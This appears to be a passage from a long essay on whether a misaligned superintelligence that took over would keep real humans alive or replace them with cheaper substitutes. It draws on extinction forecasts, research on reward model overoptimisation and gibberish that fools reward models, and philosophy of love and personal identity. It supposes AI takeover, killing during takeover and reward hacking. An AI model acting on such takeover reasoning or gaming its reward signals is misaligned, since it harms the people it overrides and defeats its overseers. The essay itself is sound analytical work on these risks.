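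Of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk, about 15 come from industrial expansion, about 5 from fighting and killing during the takeover, and 4 from AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. Slight care does little about the last two, because a preference worth a billionth of an AI's resources won't stop it if it badly needs people out of the way or badly wants to alter them.

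Even slight care would probably keep an AI from killing people through industrial expansion. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that such a motive fails. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then raises the odds of survival a little, because some AIs might have much stronger motives and others might not want to expand quickly.

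The 70 percent estimate depends mostly on the 85 percent chance that the AI has any such motive. One reader put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. With the same failure rate, this lowers the chance that a small motive saves people from the expansion to about 10 percent. Greenblatt also guessed, without much confidence, that his optimism about such motives was 60 percent due to trade, with aliens for example, and only 40 percent due to the AI's own care.

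In 2026, Levin, who admires Greenblatt's work, published a more polarised forecast. Levin gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent of people, and an 8 percent chance of any outcome in between. These odds include futures in which AIs never take over. If they do take over, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die.

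Small motives play very little part in this forecast. Levin argues that people would resist an AI that was boiling the oceans, so it would have to defeat them, and once their armies, hospitals and power grids had failed it could easily kill everyone. For billions to die and the rest survive, the AI would need to like humans enough to avoid exterminating them but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident. Levin compares this with fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill around half the passengers and crew.

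The point about resistance is good, and Greenblatt's notes contain little about it. The comparison with airliners is weaker because, unlike a falling aircraft, an AI that wanted to keep some people could stop killing once they no longer threatened it. Levin also expects some misaligned AIs to be irrational, since today's models often seem to misbehave when they are confused or acting out a malicious character. An AI like that might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, so it would be no more likely to spare people because keeping them alive took few resources.

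Neither forecast gives separate odds that an AI would care slightly about humans but satisfy that care with substitutes. Greenblatt counts emulating a person against their wishes as a death, but he doesn't list substitution among the reasons a small motive might fail. If half of the AIs with a small motive preferred substitutes, his 70 percent chance that such a motive exists and is enough would fall to 35 percent.

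## What a learned concept of "human" selects when maximised

To estimate how likely an AI is to prefer substitutes, we need some idea of what it would count as human. Premise 2 assumes that it would count some things other than real humans as at least partly human. Researchers can't test this on a superintelligence, but for more than a decade they have run a similar test on smaller networks. They take a network that has learned to recognise a category, or to predict which answers people like, and search for whatever it scores highest. The top-scoring result is often something that no person would recognise as belonging to the category.

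### Searching for the highest score

An image classifier takes the numbers that describe a picture and produces a raw score for each category it has learned, such as "lion" or "library". A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. If there are only two categories, and *s* is how far the score for "human" exceeds the score for "not human", the probability of "human" is

1/(1 + e^(−*s*))

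Developers train the classifier on labelled photographs, adjusting its connections until the right label usually gets a high probability. Its learned concept of a human is whatever internal pattern raises the probability of the label "human".

To find the picture with the highest score, researchers keep the network fixed and adjust the picture. In gradient ascent, they calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score, shift every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeat. They can also use evolutionary search, which makes random changes to many pictures, keeps the best-scoring ones and changes those again.

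A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If changing each number slightly adds a ten-thousandth of a point to the "human" score, changing them all adds 15 points, which raises the probability of "human" from 50 percent to 99.99997 percent. A person might see no difference. Training does little to prevent this, because photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures and the network was never trained to label the rest.

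Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tried both kinds of search on networks that recognised handwritten digits or photographs of objects. They found pictures that meant nothing to people but that the networks labelled with 99.99 percent confidence, including one that looked like television static and was labelled a lion. Other pictures contained some features of the object. One labelled "school bus" was just yellow and black stripes, with no wheels or windows. Such stripes were enough to tell school buses apart from the other objects in the photographs, so the network did not need to learn that a bus must also be able to carry children.

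Feature visualisation uses the same kind of search to find out what a network has learned. Plain gradient ascent tends to produce static, so researchers add constraints, such as requiring neighbouring pixels to be similar. When Google engineers used this method to generate images of dumbbells in 2015, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The network had apparently seen so many photographs of people lifting dumbbells that it had learned the arm as part of the concept.

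An AI's concept of "human" might leave out something essential that text and pictures don't directly show, such as having experiences. It might also include something incidental. Most of the people an AI assistant deals with in training are typing requests to it, so it could end up with a concept of "human" in which making requests matters more than having a body.

### What reward models score highest

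Developers often train language models with the help of a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a single score. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and adjust the reward model to predict the choices. If it gives answer A a score of *a* and answer B a score of *b*, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is usually

1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

Developers then train the language model to write answers that get high scores from the reward model. The reward model is a learned concept that developers maximise in practice, so it is better evidence about premise 2 than an image classifier.

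In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of text, and each model's vocabulary had between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them. The top answers were mostly sensible. One small model put "LOVE" first, and another from the same developer put "freedom" first. The first model also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. "Sonder" was also among the few words that scored well as both the greatest thing ever and the worst.

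The bottom of the lists was more troubling, with one model scoring "homosexuals" below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear unusually often in answers that people reject as unsafe, so the reward models learn to mark down the words themselves. An AI whose idea of a good human came from scores like these could favour some kinds of people over others without anyone intending it.

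The researchers also compared the reward models' rankings with 1.8 million choices that 12,515 people had made on a website between pairs of things, people and ideas. On average, a reward model and the website's users put a given pair in the same order about 65 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Two reward models agreed about 78 percent of the time. The users ranked "Universe" first and "Breathing" about sixteenth, but the models ranked both about 320th on average. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, and one put "Sports bra" first. The users weren't a representative sample of humanity, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, so some of the disagreement may come from how the test was done.

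No computer could score every longer answer, so the researchers searched by swapping tokens to raise the score. For the small model that scored "LOVE" highly, adding the asterisks that mark bold type raised the score from 4.6 to 9.0. One of the best longer answers to "What is the best thing ever?" was a garbled greeting that praised "authentic Love" and ended "Cheers friend!" A top answer about the worst thing ever opened with a claim to have a PhD and ended with "This famous response WINS!" These answers are much like the school bus made of stripes, because they keep the warmth, confidence and formatting that tend to go with good answers but have little content.

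A harder search can remove even that resemblance. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model that ranked first on a leading benchmark. The model gave an average score of 17.5 to answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 43.8 to gibberish optimised by a search. Random gibberish scored −3.4, so the model didn't score nonsense highly in general. Taken literally, the 26.3-point gap means that a person would prefer the GPT-5 answer only about once in 260 billion comparisons.

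More careful preference data might not remove these quirks. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same language model tended to share biases. The follow-up paper *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of these biases to the text used to pretrain the language model, before any training on human preferences.

### How quality falls as the score rises

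A reward model is useful because, up to a point, answers that score higher are better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured where that point lies. The experiments needed far more judgements than people could supply, so the researchers used a large reward model as the "gold standard" instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which answers the large one would score higher. Then they optimised a language model's answers to score higher on a small reward model and checked how the large one scored them.

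The small model's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose for a while and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. One way to push up the score is to have the language model write *n* answers and keep the best. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score then followed

*d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain in quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The next table shows what this would mean if quality peaked at the best of 1,000 answers and the formula held for much larger searches than anyone has tried.

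| Number of answers to choose from | Gain in true quality, as a share of the largest possible gain |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100% |
| A million | 78% |
| A billion | 32% |
| A trillion | −26% |

So a concept can be good enough for an ordinary search and still fail in a very thorough one. The AI in the cheapest-satisfier argument can design new beings from scratch, and there are far more than a trillion possible designs. But the formula describes the answers of modest language models, and its measure of "true" quality is only a score from a larger network.

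When the developers use reinforcement learning instead of picking the best answer, the gain is *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*), which falls more slowly after its peak and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model, so the problem doesn't come from having a separate one. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as an answer's length.

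Recent work has found the same pattern in newer systems. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined reward models that grade each step of a chain of reasoning. Language models trained on these grades earned nearly perfect scores, but the accuracy of their final answers stayed the same. Some of the gain in scores came from style. According to the paper's summary of earlier research, larger reward models delay the decline but don't prevent it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of more preference data, so it is hard to say how much additional data would help.

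Overoptimised answers look different depending on how far the search has gone. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), they can be repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style. At that stage they are caricatures of good answers, and only a much harder search produces gibberish. If an AI's concept of "human" behaves similarly, a moderate search might produce exaggerated people, perhaps unusually grateful or talkative ones, before it produced anything that wasn't a person.

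### Concepts that hold up better

Some networks have much more sensible maxima. In adversarial training, developers repeatedly look for small changes to a photograph that would make the network mislabel it, then train the network to give the right label anyway. This stops the network from relying on faint patterns that people don't notice. Researchers at MIT showed in 2019 that maximising a category's score in these networks produces pictures with recognisable parts of the right object. A "dog" has fur, eyes and a snout, although they may be in odd places. This is good evidence that the static came from weaknesses in how developers trained the earlier networks, and that maximising a learned concept needn't produce nonsense.

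Developers can also make the search more cautious. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) treats the reward model as only a rough guide and trains an agent to do well even under the worst true reward compatible with it. In several test environments, its agents had better worst-case results and behaved more stably than agents trained with earlier methods.

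This kind of caution would favour real humans. The AI learned the concept from them, so it can be surer that they count as human than that an emulation or a newly designed being does. But the AI would have to be cautious about its own preference, whereas developers currently add such caution from outside to keep a system's behaviour close to what they want. A superintelligence could also study whether these other beings count as human until it was no longer unsure.

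### Grace's faces

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, used computer-generated faces to argue that AI might learn human values well enough. She was responding to Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, because leaving out one part of it could ruin the future. For example, an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace argued that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet networks that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. Children drawing from memory and philosophers trying to write down everything people value do make that kind of mistake.

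Her examples came from a website that shows a new computer-generated face on each visit. Almost all the faces look normal, though she once saw one made of green goo. She thought that if AI learned her values as well as it had learned faces, it might carry them out better than she did. She couldn't describe a slight error in an AI's values that would cause a disaster, and asked what one would be like. She acknowledged that training might produce an AI that only pretends to share our values, in which case its real goals could be almost anything.

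Soares was unimpressed that an AI can work out what a face is. He replied that he would take notice when the most face-like image possible looked human. Other people then argued about what "most face-like" means. One commenter used a face generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a face, and set every number to its most probable value, zero. The result was an ordinary face. But Soares apparently meant the image that scores highest with a network that judges whether something is a face, and that method has a much worse record of producing human-looking faces.

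The dispute is partly about how an AI would make plans. A generator produces typical examples, while a planner searches for the best option it can find. Knowing what is most typical is little help in writing an excellent essay, and the most probable text according to a language model may be one word repeated. But an AI could plan by generating many realistic futures and choosing a good one. Image generators already combine a learned model of what is realistic with a score for how well a picture fits a request, and the faces they produce look fine.

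One participant in the argument expected this combination to fail for things the generator had never seen. For example, a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces and then steered towards "face" would probably produce nightmarish results. If that is right, a sense of the typical would be a poor guide for an AI rebuilding the solar system, because its training contains nothing similar. Today's language models learn both to produce typical text and to earn high scores. The more their goals come from learning to earn high scores, the less reassuring the example of generated faces is.

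Grace's argument still seems strong against the idea that a learned concept will be missing something as obvious as a nose, but it gives much less reason to expect an AI to keep real humans. The website she used, This Person Does Not Exist, generates realistic faces that belong to nobody. An AI that had learned "human" just as well could fill a habitat with perfectly good humans without including anyone now alive. This may also answer her question about slight errors, since an AI could share nearly all our values and differ only in not caring who the people are.

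### Taking "human" apart

In all these experiments, the concept stays fixed during the search for whatever fits it best. In a 2024 online debate about whether AIs would be slightly kind, one participant argued that an AI might also change the concept itself. On this argument, "niceness" and "human" are made of simpler parts, and an AI that examined its own values would find those parts and work out which ones it cared about. It could then combine those into something new that isn't human, but that has everything the AI cared about in humans and suits its other goals better.

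The participant compared this to someone who loves their country's culture. Such a person, if able to rewrite every detail of it, would probably keep what they liked and change so much of the rest that others who loved the culture would no longer recognise it.

The essay *niceness is unnatural* gives another reason to expect drift. Human kindness depends on many details, such as how long someone's patience lasts, what counts as cheating and how to guard against fakers. A very different mind would probably fill in these details differently. "Human" is much easier to define than "nice", since there are eight billion examples and they share almost all their DNA. But an AI that cared about people's conversation, for example, might regard their DNA as unnecessary.

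As an important exception, the participant noted that most people wouldn't take their friends apart and rebuild them in a more pleasing form, even if they could. The participant didn't expect an AI to care about us like this. People learned to care well for one another over many generations because those who were treated badly pushed back, but an AI that had already taken over could ignore complaints.

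Another person in the debate thought an AI might stop caring about the concept. Someone in ancient times might have expected future civilisations to look after the gods of the sky, but we spend nothing on them because we concluded that they don't exist. An AI might come to see "what weaker creatures want" as a similar confusion. Greenblatt replied that most people, even after long reflection, would still want to preserve existing humans who wanted to live. The comparison with gods also has a weakness, since humans exist and an AI wouldn't discover otherwise by thinking harder.

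The argument about taking concepts apart is more plausible, but it rests on analogies with people rather than on experiments. It also assumes that new beings can meet every criterion in the AI's concept of "human". They can match any list of qualities, such as being clever, funny or able to suffer, but they can't have been alive before the takeover. If the concept includes a person's history, nothing newly made will satisfy every part of it.

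### A high score is not a goal

The experiments also don't directly show what an AI would want, because an image classifier has a concept of a lion but no desire for lions to exist. A superintelligence would use its concept of "human" to recognise people, predict them and talk about them, which doesn't require it to look for whatever activates the concept most strongly. Human brains are similar. A picture optimised to excite the part of your brain that detects faces might look monstrous. Cartoonists may already exploit this a little by drawing enormous eyes, but people who enjoy cartoons don't want cartoon characters to replace the people they care about.

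If the AI wants there to be humans, it could check a pattern of static that triggered its concept of a human and find that nobody was there. It would then regard the static as a mistake, as a person would after realising they had greeted a shop dummy. The strangest results, the gibberish and the static, are therefore poor guides to what such an AI would build. This doesn't rule out emulations or newly made people, since the AI could examine them as closely as it liked and still count them as human.

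An AI could also know about an error in its training without wanting to correct it. People who drink diet cola know that it tastes sweet without containing sugar, and many buy it for that reason. Similarly, a superintelligence would understand that its makers meant it to care about real people. If training had instead made it value something that real people tend to provide, such as approval, it could know how that happened and still prefer to get it from a source that needs fewer resources.

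How much an AI gains from a higher score depends on how its satisfaction rises with the score. Suppose its satisfaction is proportional to the probability that something is human, calculated from the raw score with the logistic function. A real person with a raw score of 10 would already give 99.995 percent of full satisfaction, so a substitute with a score of 20 could add only about 0.005 percent. If the AI gives its preference about humans a weight of a millionth, that gain is worth about 45 trillionths of its resources, roughly what it would lose by delaying its expansion for three months. The AI might still make the switch if it had no other reason to keep the originals, but valuing them even 0.005 percent more would be enough to stop it. If its satisfaction instead rose with the raw score, as with a reward model, there would be no ceiling, and such a slight attachment to real people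 would not prevent the switch.

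## Caring about these people or about people of this kind

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI wants something that fits its idea of a human. The second main reply to the cheapest-satisfier argument is that the AI might instead care about particular people, and keep caring about them even if something else fitted that idea better. Premise 2 would then be false, because a newly made human can't satisfy a preference about somebody else.

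### A dog or this dog

Someone who wants a dog will probably be happy with any healthy, friendly dog from the shelter. Someone who wants their own runaway dog back won't be happy with another one, even if it is better behaved. Philosophers call the first desire de dicto (Latin for "about what is said") and the second de re ("about the thing"). Caring de dicto means wanting some description to be met, whoever or whatever meets it, while caring de re means caring about particular individuals, whatever description they fit.

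In logical notation, with *W* for "the AI wants it to be true that" and ∃*x* for "there is some *x* such that", the two are:

- de dicto: *W*(∃*x*: *x* is human and *x* does well)
- de re: ∃*x*: *x* is human and *W*(*x* does well)

In the first line, the AI wants some *x* or other to do well, so any human will do. In the second, *x* is a particular person, and the AI wants that person to do well. Ordinary sentences are often ambiguous between the two. If a voter wants the mayor to be happy, she may care about the present mayor and try to cheer him up, or she may want the town to have a happy mayor, in which case she could elect a more cheerful one.

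In the earlier examples, *d* measured how far a substitute fell short of real humans in the AI's view. If the AI's care is purely de re, meaning that it cares only about these particular people, new humans fall short completely and *d* is 1. A patient AI would then shelter everyone if the weight of its care were above about 15 trillionths, the share of its resources it would lose by delaying a month. Emulations of the same people are a harder case, because the AI might count a copy of Maria as Maria.

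*W* can mislead in another way. *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* discusses a third reading of such sentences, which Janet Fodor identified in 1979. Suppose a man who has never heard of poodles wants a small, curly-haired dog that doesn't shed. We might say he wants a poodle, although he has no particular poodle in mind and doesn't think of what he wants as a poodle. An AI could want humans in this sense. If it wanted things that hold conversations and show gratitude, then as long as only humans did both, we might say it wanted humans.

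### Why a duplicate might not do

In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, the philosopher Christopher Grau describes a $2.3 million project to clone a dog called Missy. Her owners accepted that the clone wouldn't be Missy, but hoped to keep loving in it what they had loved in her. Unlike critics who thought the owners too sentimental, Grau thinks they weren't sentimental enough. If they could transfer their love to any dog with the same coat and temperament, perhaps they had only ever loved those traits.

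Robert Nozick wrote in 1974 that an adult may come to love someone because of that person's characteristics, but that the love doesn't transfer to someone else with the same characteristics, or even to someone who scores higher on them. Grau tests this by imagining that a close friend leaves forever for a planet exactly like ours, where she will do just as well, and that an exact duplicate takes her place here. Grau expects most people to feel they have still lost something. Anyone who doubts this can imagine being the one who leaves and learning that the friend left behind doesn't mind the exchange.

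This is a philosopher's judgement about how people would react, not a survey result. Grau says in *Love and History* (2010) that he knows of no study of whether such reactions differ between cultures.

The same essay defends Robert Kraut's explanation of how love could work this way, which compares love to a name. On an older theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker has in mind. Saul Kripke showed that this often gives the wrong answer. Someone might know nothing about the singer Chubby Checker and believe only, wrongly, that he wrote "The Twist". When they use his name, they are still talking about Checker rather than the song's actual writer, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to Checker. Kraut thinks that, similarly, a person's qualities may cause someone to love them, but the history of that love ties it to that particular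 person.

Ingmar Persson objects that people can only cause love through their features, so we must love the features, and anyone else who had them would do as well. Grau replies that this confuses the reason love began with the person it is for. If he is right, an AI that came to care about people because they were funny or curious could still care about the people themselves, and not just about humor and curiosity, though his reply doesn't show that this is likely.

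Velleman (1999), in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, takes a different approach, based on Kant's distinction between things with a price, which an equivalent could replace, and things with a dignity, which have no equivalent. Velleman thinks all people have the same value, roughly because they can all care about things and reflect on what they care about. But he thinks the right response to this value is to appreciate each person alone and refuse to compare them with possible replacements. On this account, one general attitude would cover everybody, so an AI wouldn't need eight billion separate attachments.

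An AI could care only slightly about people and still regard them as irreplaceable. You might refuse to swap an old concert ticket for an identical one, and still not go back into a burning house for it. An AI could feel the same way about people, and keep them only while this took very little. That looks very unlike respect for their dignity, since an AI that will give up a billionth of its resources for people and no more is weighing them against other things it wants.

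### A bias towards what exists

Love is a lot to expect of an AI that cares only slightly. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a milder attitude, a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. One can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and an AI that valued people this way might keep even those it had never dealt with. One can also value a thing because of its special relation to oneself, which might lead an AI to keep its makers. Cohen adds that we should accept some things as given and not shape everything to our aims. An AI that shared this attitude would have a reason not to edit anybody.

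Cohen thought that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one has treated the first as a mere container for beauty. But he didn't think the bias was unlimited. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprints Cohen's essay, expresses the limit as a formula. If the existing thing has value *x* and its replacement would have value *y*, one should replace it only if

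*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

where Δ(*x*) is the extra value it has as this particular thing. If an AI valued a living person at 1, with an extra 0.1 for being that person, it would keep them unless the replacement was worth more than 1.1.

This might be enough if the AI already had all the humans it wanted and was choosing between two ways of having them, but it would be far too little if the AI added up the value of lives without limit. On Bostrom's figures, the 15 trillionths of its resources that the AI would lose by sheltering everyone could support about 1.5 × 10^47 emulated lives, or 2 × 10^37 for each person sheltered. Δ(*x*) would therefore have to be roughly 2 × 10^37 times the value of a life.

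Nobody has faced such an offer, so human behaviour is a poor guide to how strong an attachment would have to be. People do accept replacement for much smaller gains when the thing isn't a loved one. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, mentions an artist who destroys one painting while making a better one, and a historic building that has become a fire hazard.

Bader also finds a flaw in treating the bias as extra value, because the replacement will have extra value too once it exists. An AI that looked ahead would therefore compare *x* + Δ(*x*) with *y* + Δ(*y*). If the two extras are equal, they cancel out, and the AI would switch for even a slight improvement. To prevent this, the bias has to favour what exists when the AI makes its choice. Even then, it would protect the substitutes as soon as the AI had made them.

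Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, gives a similar example, in which we have a valuable medieval fake of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could exchange it for the original. Nebel thinks we should, but a bias towards whatever already exists would favour keeping the fake. Likewise, an AI that had stored people's brains during a takeover and had since made new humans might be reluctant to give up the new ones to bring the old ones back.

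Bader suggests treating existing things as having a status that must be respected, rather than giving them extra value. For an AI, such a status would work much like the constraint against killing described earlier.

An AI might also keep the original people because it thought they were better. Sass points out that a thing's history can add to its value, as with the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. An AI whose concept of a human included having lived before the takeover would reject new humans even if its care was de dicto. But this might not save many people. Grau observes that a Jimi Hendrix fan might reject a new copy of a guitar Hendrix played, yet still swap one guitar Hendrix played for another. Similarly, an AI that valued people for having lived before the takeover might be satisfied with keeping a thousand of them.

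### People and "what is right"

An AI could also spare people because it wanted to do the right thing. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that good people care directly about those they help. In his view, someone who helps others only out of a desire to do whatever is right has made a fetish of morality. He was attacking the theory that moral judgements don't motivate people by themselves, which he thought forced its supporters to describe good people this way. Bosco (2025) questions whether the charge is as decisive as Smith believed.

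The complaint is related to an example from Bernard Williams that Velleman discusses. A man can save only one of several people in danger, and he saves his wife. She might hope his only thought was that she was his wife, and not also that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations of this kind.

Smith uses the same Latin terms but applies them to rightness. People care about what is right de re if they care about the things that are in fact right, such as equality or other people's welfare. These things can be quite general. An AI that wanted as much human welfare as possible would care about welfare directly, so Smith's charge of fetishism wouldn't apply, but the AI might still replace everyone.

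Lillehammer (1997) replied to Smith that wanting to do what is right, whatever that is, isn't a fetish, and that caring directly isn't always morally better. Someone who no longer loves a sick parent may still visit because they think they should. A motive like this might lead an AI to protect people it felt nothing for, but that would depend on what the AI thought was right. Nebel notes that classical utilitarians believe morality can require us to end a worthwhile life to create another one. An AI that agreed with them, and could make happier humans, might think it should replace us.

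### Growing out of it

Attachment to particular people may be a bias that a sufficiently thoughtful mind would correct. Plato's *Symposium* contains an early version of this idea, which Grau discusses. The priestess Diotima tells Socrates that a lover should begin with one beautiful body, notice that other bodies are just as beautiful, and care less about the first. The lover then moves on to beautiful souls and the beauty of the sciences, and ends by loving beauty itself. Love of people belongs to the lower stages. Greenblatt similarly expects that reflection would make an AI's goals less specific.

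Derek Parfit came to a similar conclusion about duplicates. In his example, Mary Smith makes an exact replica of herself, including her memories. Parfit thought that someone who loved Mary ought to love the replica too, and would have no good reason to refuse.

Grau answers that valuing individuals needs no justification because it is one of the basic human tendencies we rely on when we give reasons. It is therefore unreasoned but not irrational. This seems right. An AI that cared about Maria and not about her duplicate wouldn't be making a factual mistake or contradicting itself, so it could keep its attachment however intelligent it became. But if there is no reason behind the attachment, an AI that began to lose it would have no argument for keeping it, except that the AI still cared about Maria and could see that she would be worse off.

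### Keeping track of Maria

De re care also needs a way of picking out its object that keeps working as the AI learns more. Suppose an AI first knows Maria as the sender of certain messages. Later it learns about her body and her brain. Later still, it may understand the world through a physics no human has thought of, in which people aren't a basic category. At each stage it has to work out what in its new model of the world corresponds to Maria. If it cares about whoever sends messages from her account, a chatbot with her password could replace her without the AI losing anything it cares about.

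Kripke's account of names suggests that the AI should care about whatever the messages came from. People referred to water for thousands of years before anyone knew it was H2O, and they were talking about the same substance all along. Similarly, an AI could refer to Maria while being badly wrong about what people are.

But the messages came from Maria's phone, her fingers and her brain as well as from her. To identify which of these it cares about, the AI needs a concept of a person, so the problem with learned concepts still applies, in a milder form. A poor concept of "human" could lead an AI with de dicto care to fill the galaxies with something strange, while an AI with de re care might preserve the wrong part of Maria.

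The word "now" could cause another failure. An AI might care about "the people who are alive now". If "now" always means the day of the takeover, the phrase refers to eight billion particular individuals. If "now" means whenever the AI applies the phrase, it refers to whoever is alive at that time, including any substitutes. Nobody is replacing the population during training, so the two versions would lead to nearly the same behaviour, and training would do little to settle which one the AI had.

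### What training could teach

A language model's training text names some individuals, such as politicians and novelists, but the model learns far more from it about kinds of people, such as nurses, teenagers and people who have just lost a job. The model also talks with particular people, though usually briefly and often without learning their names. When developers adjust the network, they combine the results of a vast number of conversations, so the lasting changes are mostly those that help with users in general. An AI that learned to care about "the user" in this way would be like the voter who wants the mayor, whoever that is, to be happy.

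Training might produce de re care even though a person and a perfect imitation would always earn the AI the same score, since the score depends only on what the scoring system can observe. Human beings are in much the same position. Our senses couldn't tell a friend from a perfect duplicate, and natural selection never rewarded anybody for spotting one, yet many people still care which is which. They seem to inherit a general tendency to become attached, and their experiences determine which individuals they become attached to.

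An AI might pick up a similar tendency, especially if it worked with the same people for years and remembered them. It could also learn from the many expressions of grief and loyalty in human writing, though it might learn only to write like a loyal friend without becoming loyal.

No study seems to have tested directly whether a trained model cares about particular people. Researchers could try a version of Grau's swap, in which an AI agent works with one simulated user for a long time and then could switch to a similar user who takes slightly less effort to help. Refusing to switch would be only weak evidence that the agent cares about that particular user, because it might just be doing what a loyal character in a story would do. Training seems more likely to produce care about people in general, but this is a guess based on how training works.

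### From one friend to the unborn

The protection de re care would offer depends on whom the AI cares about. The table compares four attitudes an AI might have, assuming the AI acts on them.

| What the AI cares about | One person it knows | Everyone now alive | People not yet born |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That there are humans doing well | Replaceable | Replaceable | Any humans will do |
| The people it is attached to | Safe | Only those people are safe | No protection |
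| Each living person, known or not | Safe | Safe | No reason to create them |
| Humanity as a single thing | Replaceable | Replaceable | Needs new members of some kind |

Suppose the AI has known Maria for ten years. Grau thinks people become irreplaceable to each other through shared history, which Maria and the AI have. Sheltering one person would also delay the AI's expansion far less than sheltering eight billion, so a very faint attachment might be enough to save her. But the same AI could save a few thousand developers and regular users and let everyone else die, because it shares no history with babies or with people who have never used an AI.

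Maria's own attachments might help some of them. Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that losing things we are attached to is painful, which gives us a reason to favour them over things nobody is attached to. An AI that wanted Maria to be happy would therefore have a reason to keep her family. But if it only wanted to spare her the pain, convincing replacements would do just as well, provided she never found out.

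To keep everyone now alive, the AI would have to care about strangers. Nebel describes Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves being attached to it, which requires acquaintance. A superintelligence could probably become acquainted with everyone alive, but it might not grow fond of them. Nebel objects that attachment can't be the full explanation, because we have reason to preserve wildernesses that no human has ever touched. Nebel proposes instead that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it because survival is good for it. A replacement can't make up for the loss, since the new person's happy life does nothing for the one who died. An AI that cared about people in this way would protect all eight billion. But Nebel is describing reasons that people have, and these might not move an AI.

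An AI could also be attached to humanity as a whole and still replace everyone in it. Grau allows that someone could treat an entire set of things as one irreplaceable unit. Caring about humanity in this way would be de re care, but for something whose members are nearly all replaced every century anyway. One of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving was his Oxford college, All Souls, which likewise stays the same college as its fellows come and go.

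People not yet born are the hardest case, because there is nobody yet for the AI to be attached to. Nebel's proposal gives no reason to create them either. It relies on the view, which many philosophers hold, that coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing. An AI with this attitude could look after everyone now alive while ensuring that they had no children.

Cohen did extend his bias to future things, but Bader argues that it then protects only the existence of some future thing, because it can't favour a particular one when either of two replacements might come into existence. After a takeover, this would apply to almost every future child, because the AI's actions would affect everybody's daily life, and even a small change in when a couple conceives produces a different child. The AI might want there to be a next generation without having particular children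 in mind, so emulations might be enough. Living people could object, but that would matter only if the AI also cared about what they wanted.

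## Whether a copy replaces the person copied

An AI that cares about a particular person, Maria, might still replace her body with an emulation if it thinks the emulation is Maria. Caring about particular people (de re care) therefore protects living people only if the AI is also right about what it takes for a person to go on existing.

Philosophers call this the problem of personal identity. By "identity" they mean being one and the same thing, which is different from being alike. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, while a white ball painted red remains the same ball. If Maria's emulation remembered her childhood and told the same jokes, would it be her or only someone very like her?

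### What might make someone the same person

The most popular answer among philosophers is psychological continuity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, a later person is psychologically connected with you if their mental states exist largely because of yours, as when they remember what you did or still hold your beliefs. On this view, a chain of these connections makes someone the same person over time. An old woman who has forgotten the library fine she paid as a student is still the same person as that student, because she remembers her career as a lawyer, and as a lawyer she remembered the fine.

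Supporters of this view disagree about what has to cause the chain. Some require the normal cause, the survival of enough of the brain. Others accept any reliable cause, including a machine that accurately copies a mind. Only the second version could count an emulation as Maria.

Other philosophers think our survival is a biological matter. Animalists hold that each of us is a human animal, and an emulation isn't an animal. They usually accept the strange consequence that if surgeons moved Maria's brain into another woman's head, Maria would stay behind with an empty skull and the other woman would have a new brain.

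A smaller group believes that identity is a further fact beyond any physical or psychological continuity, perhaps the presence of a particular soul. Memories and bodies would then be only evidence of who somebody is, and an AI that took this view might never find out whether an emulation was Maria.

### The teletransporter

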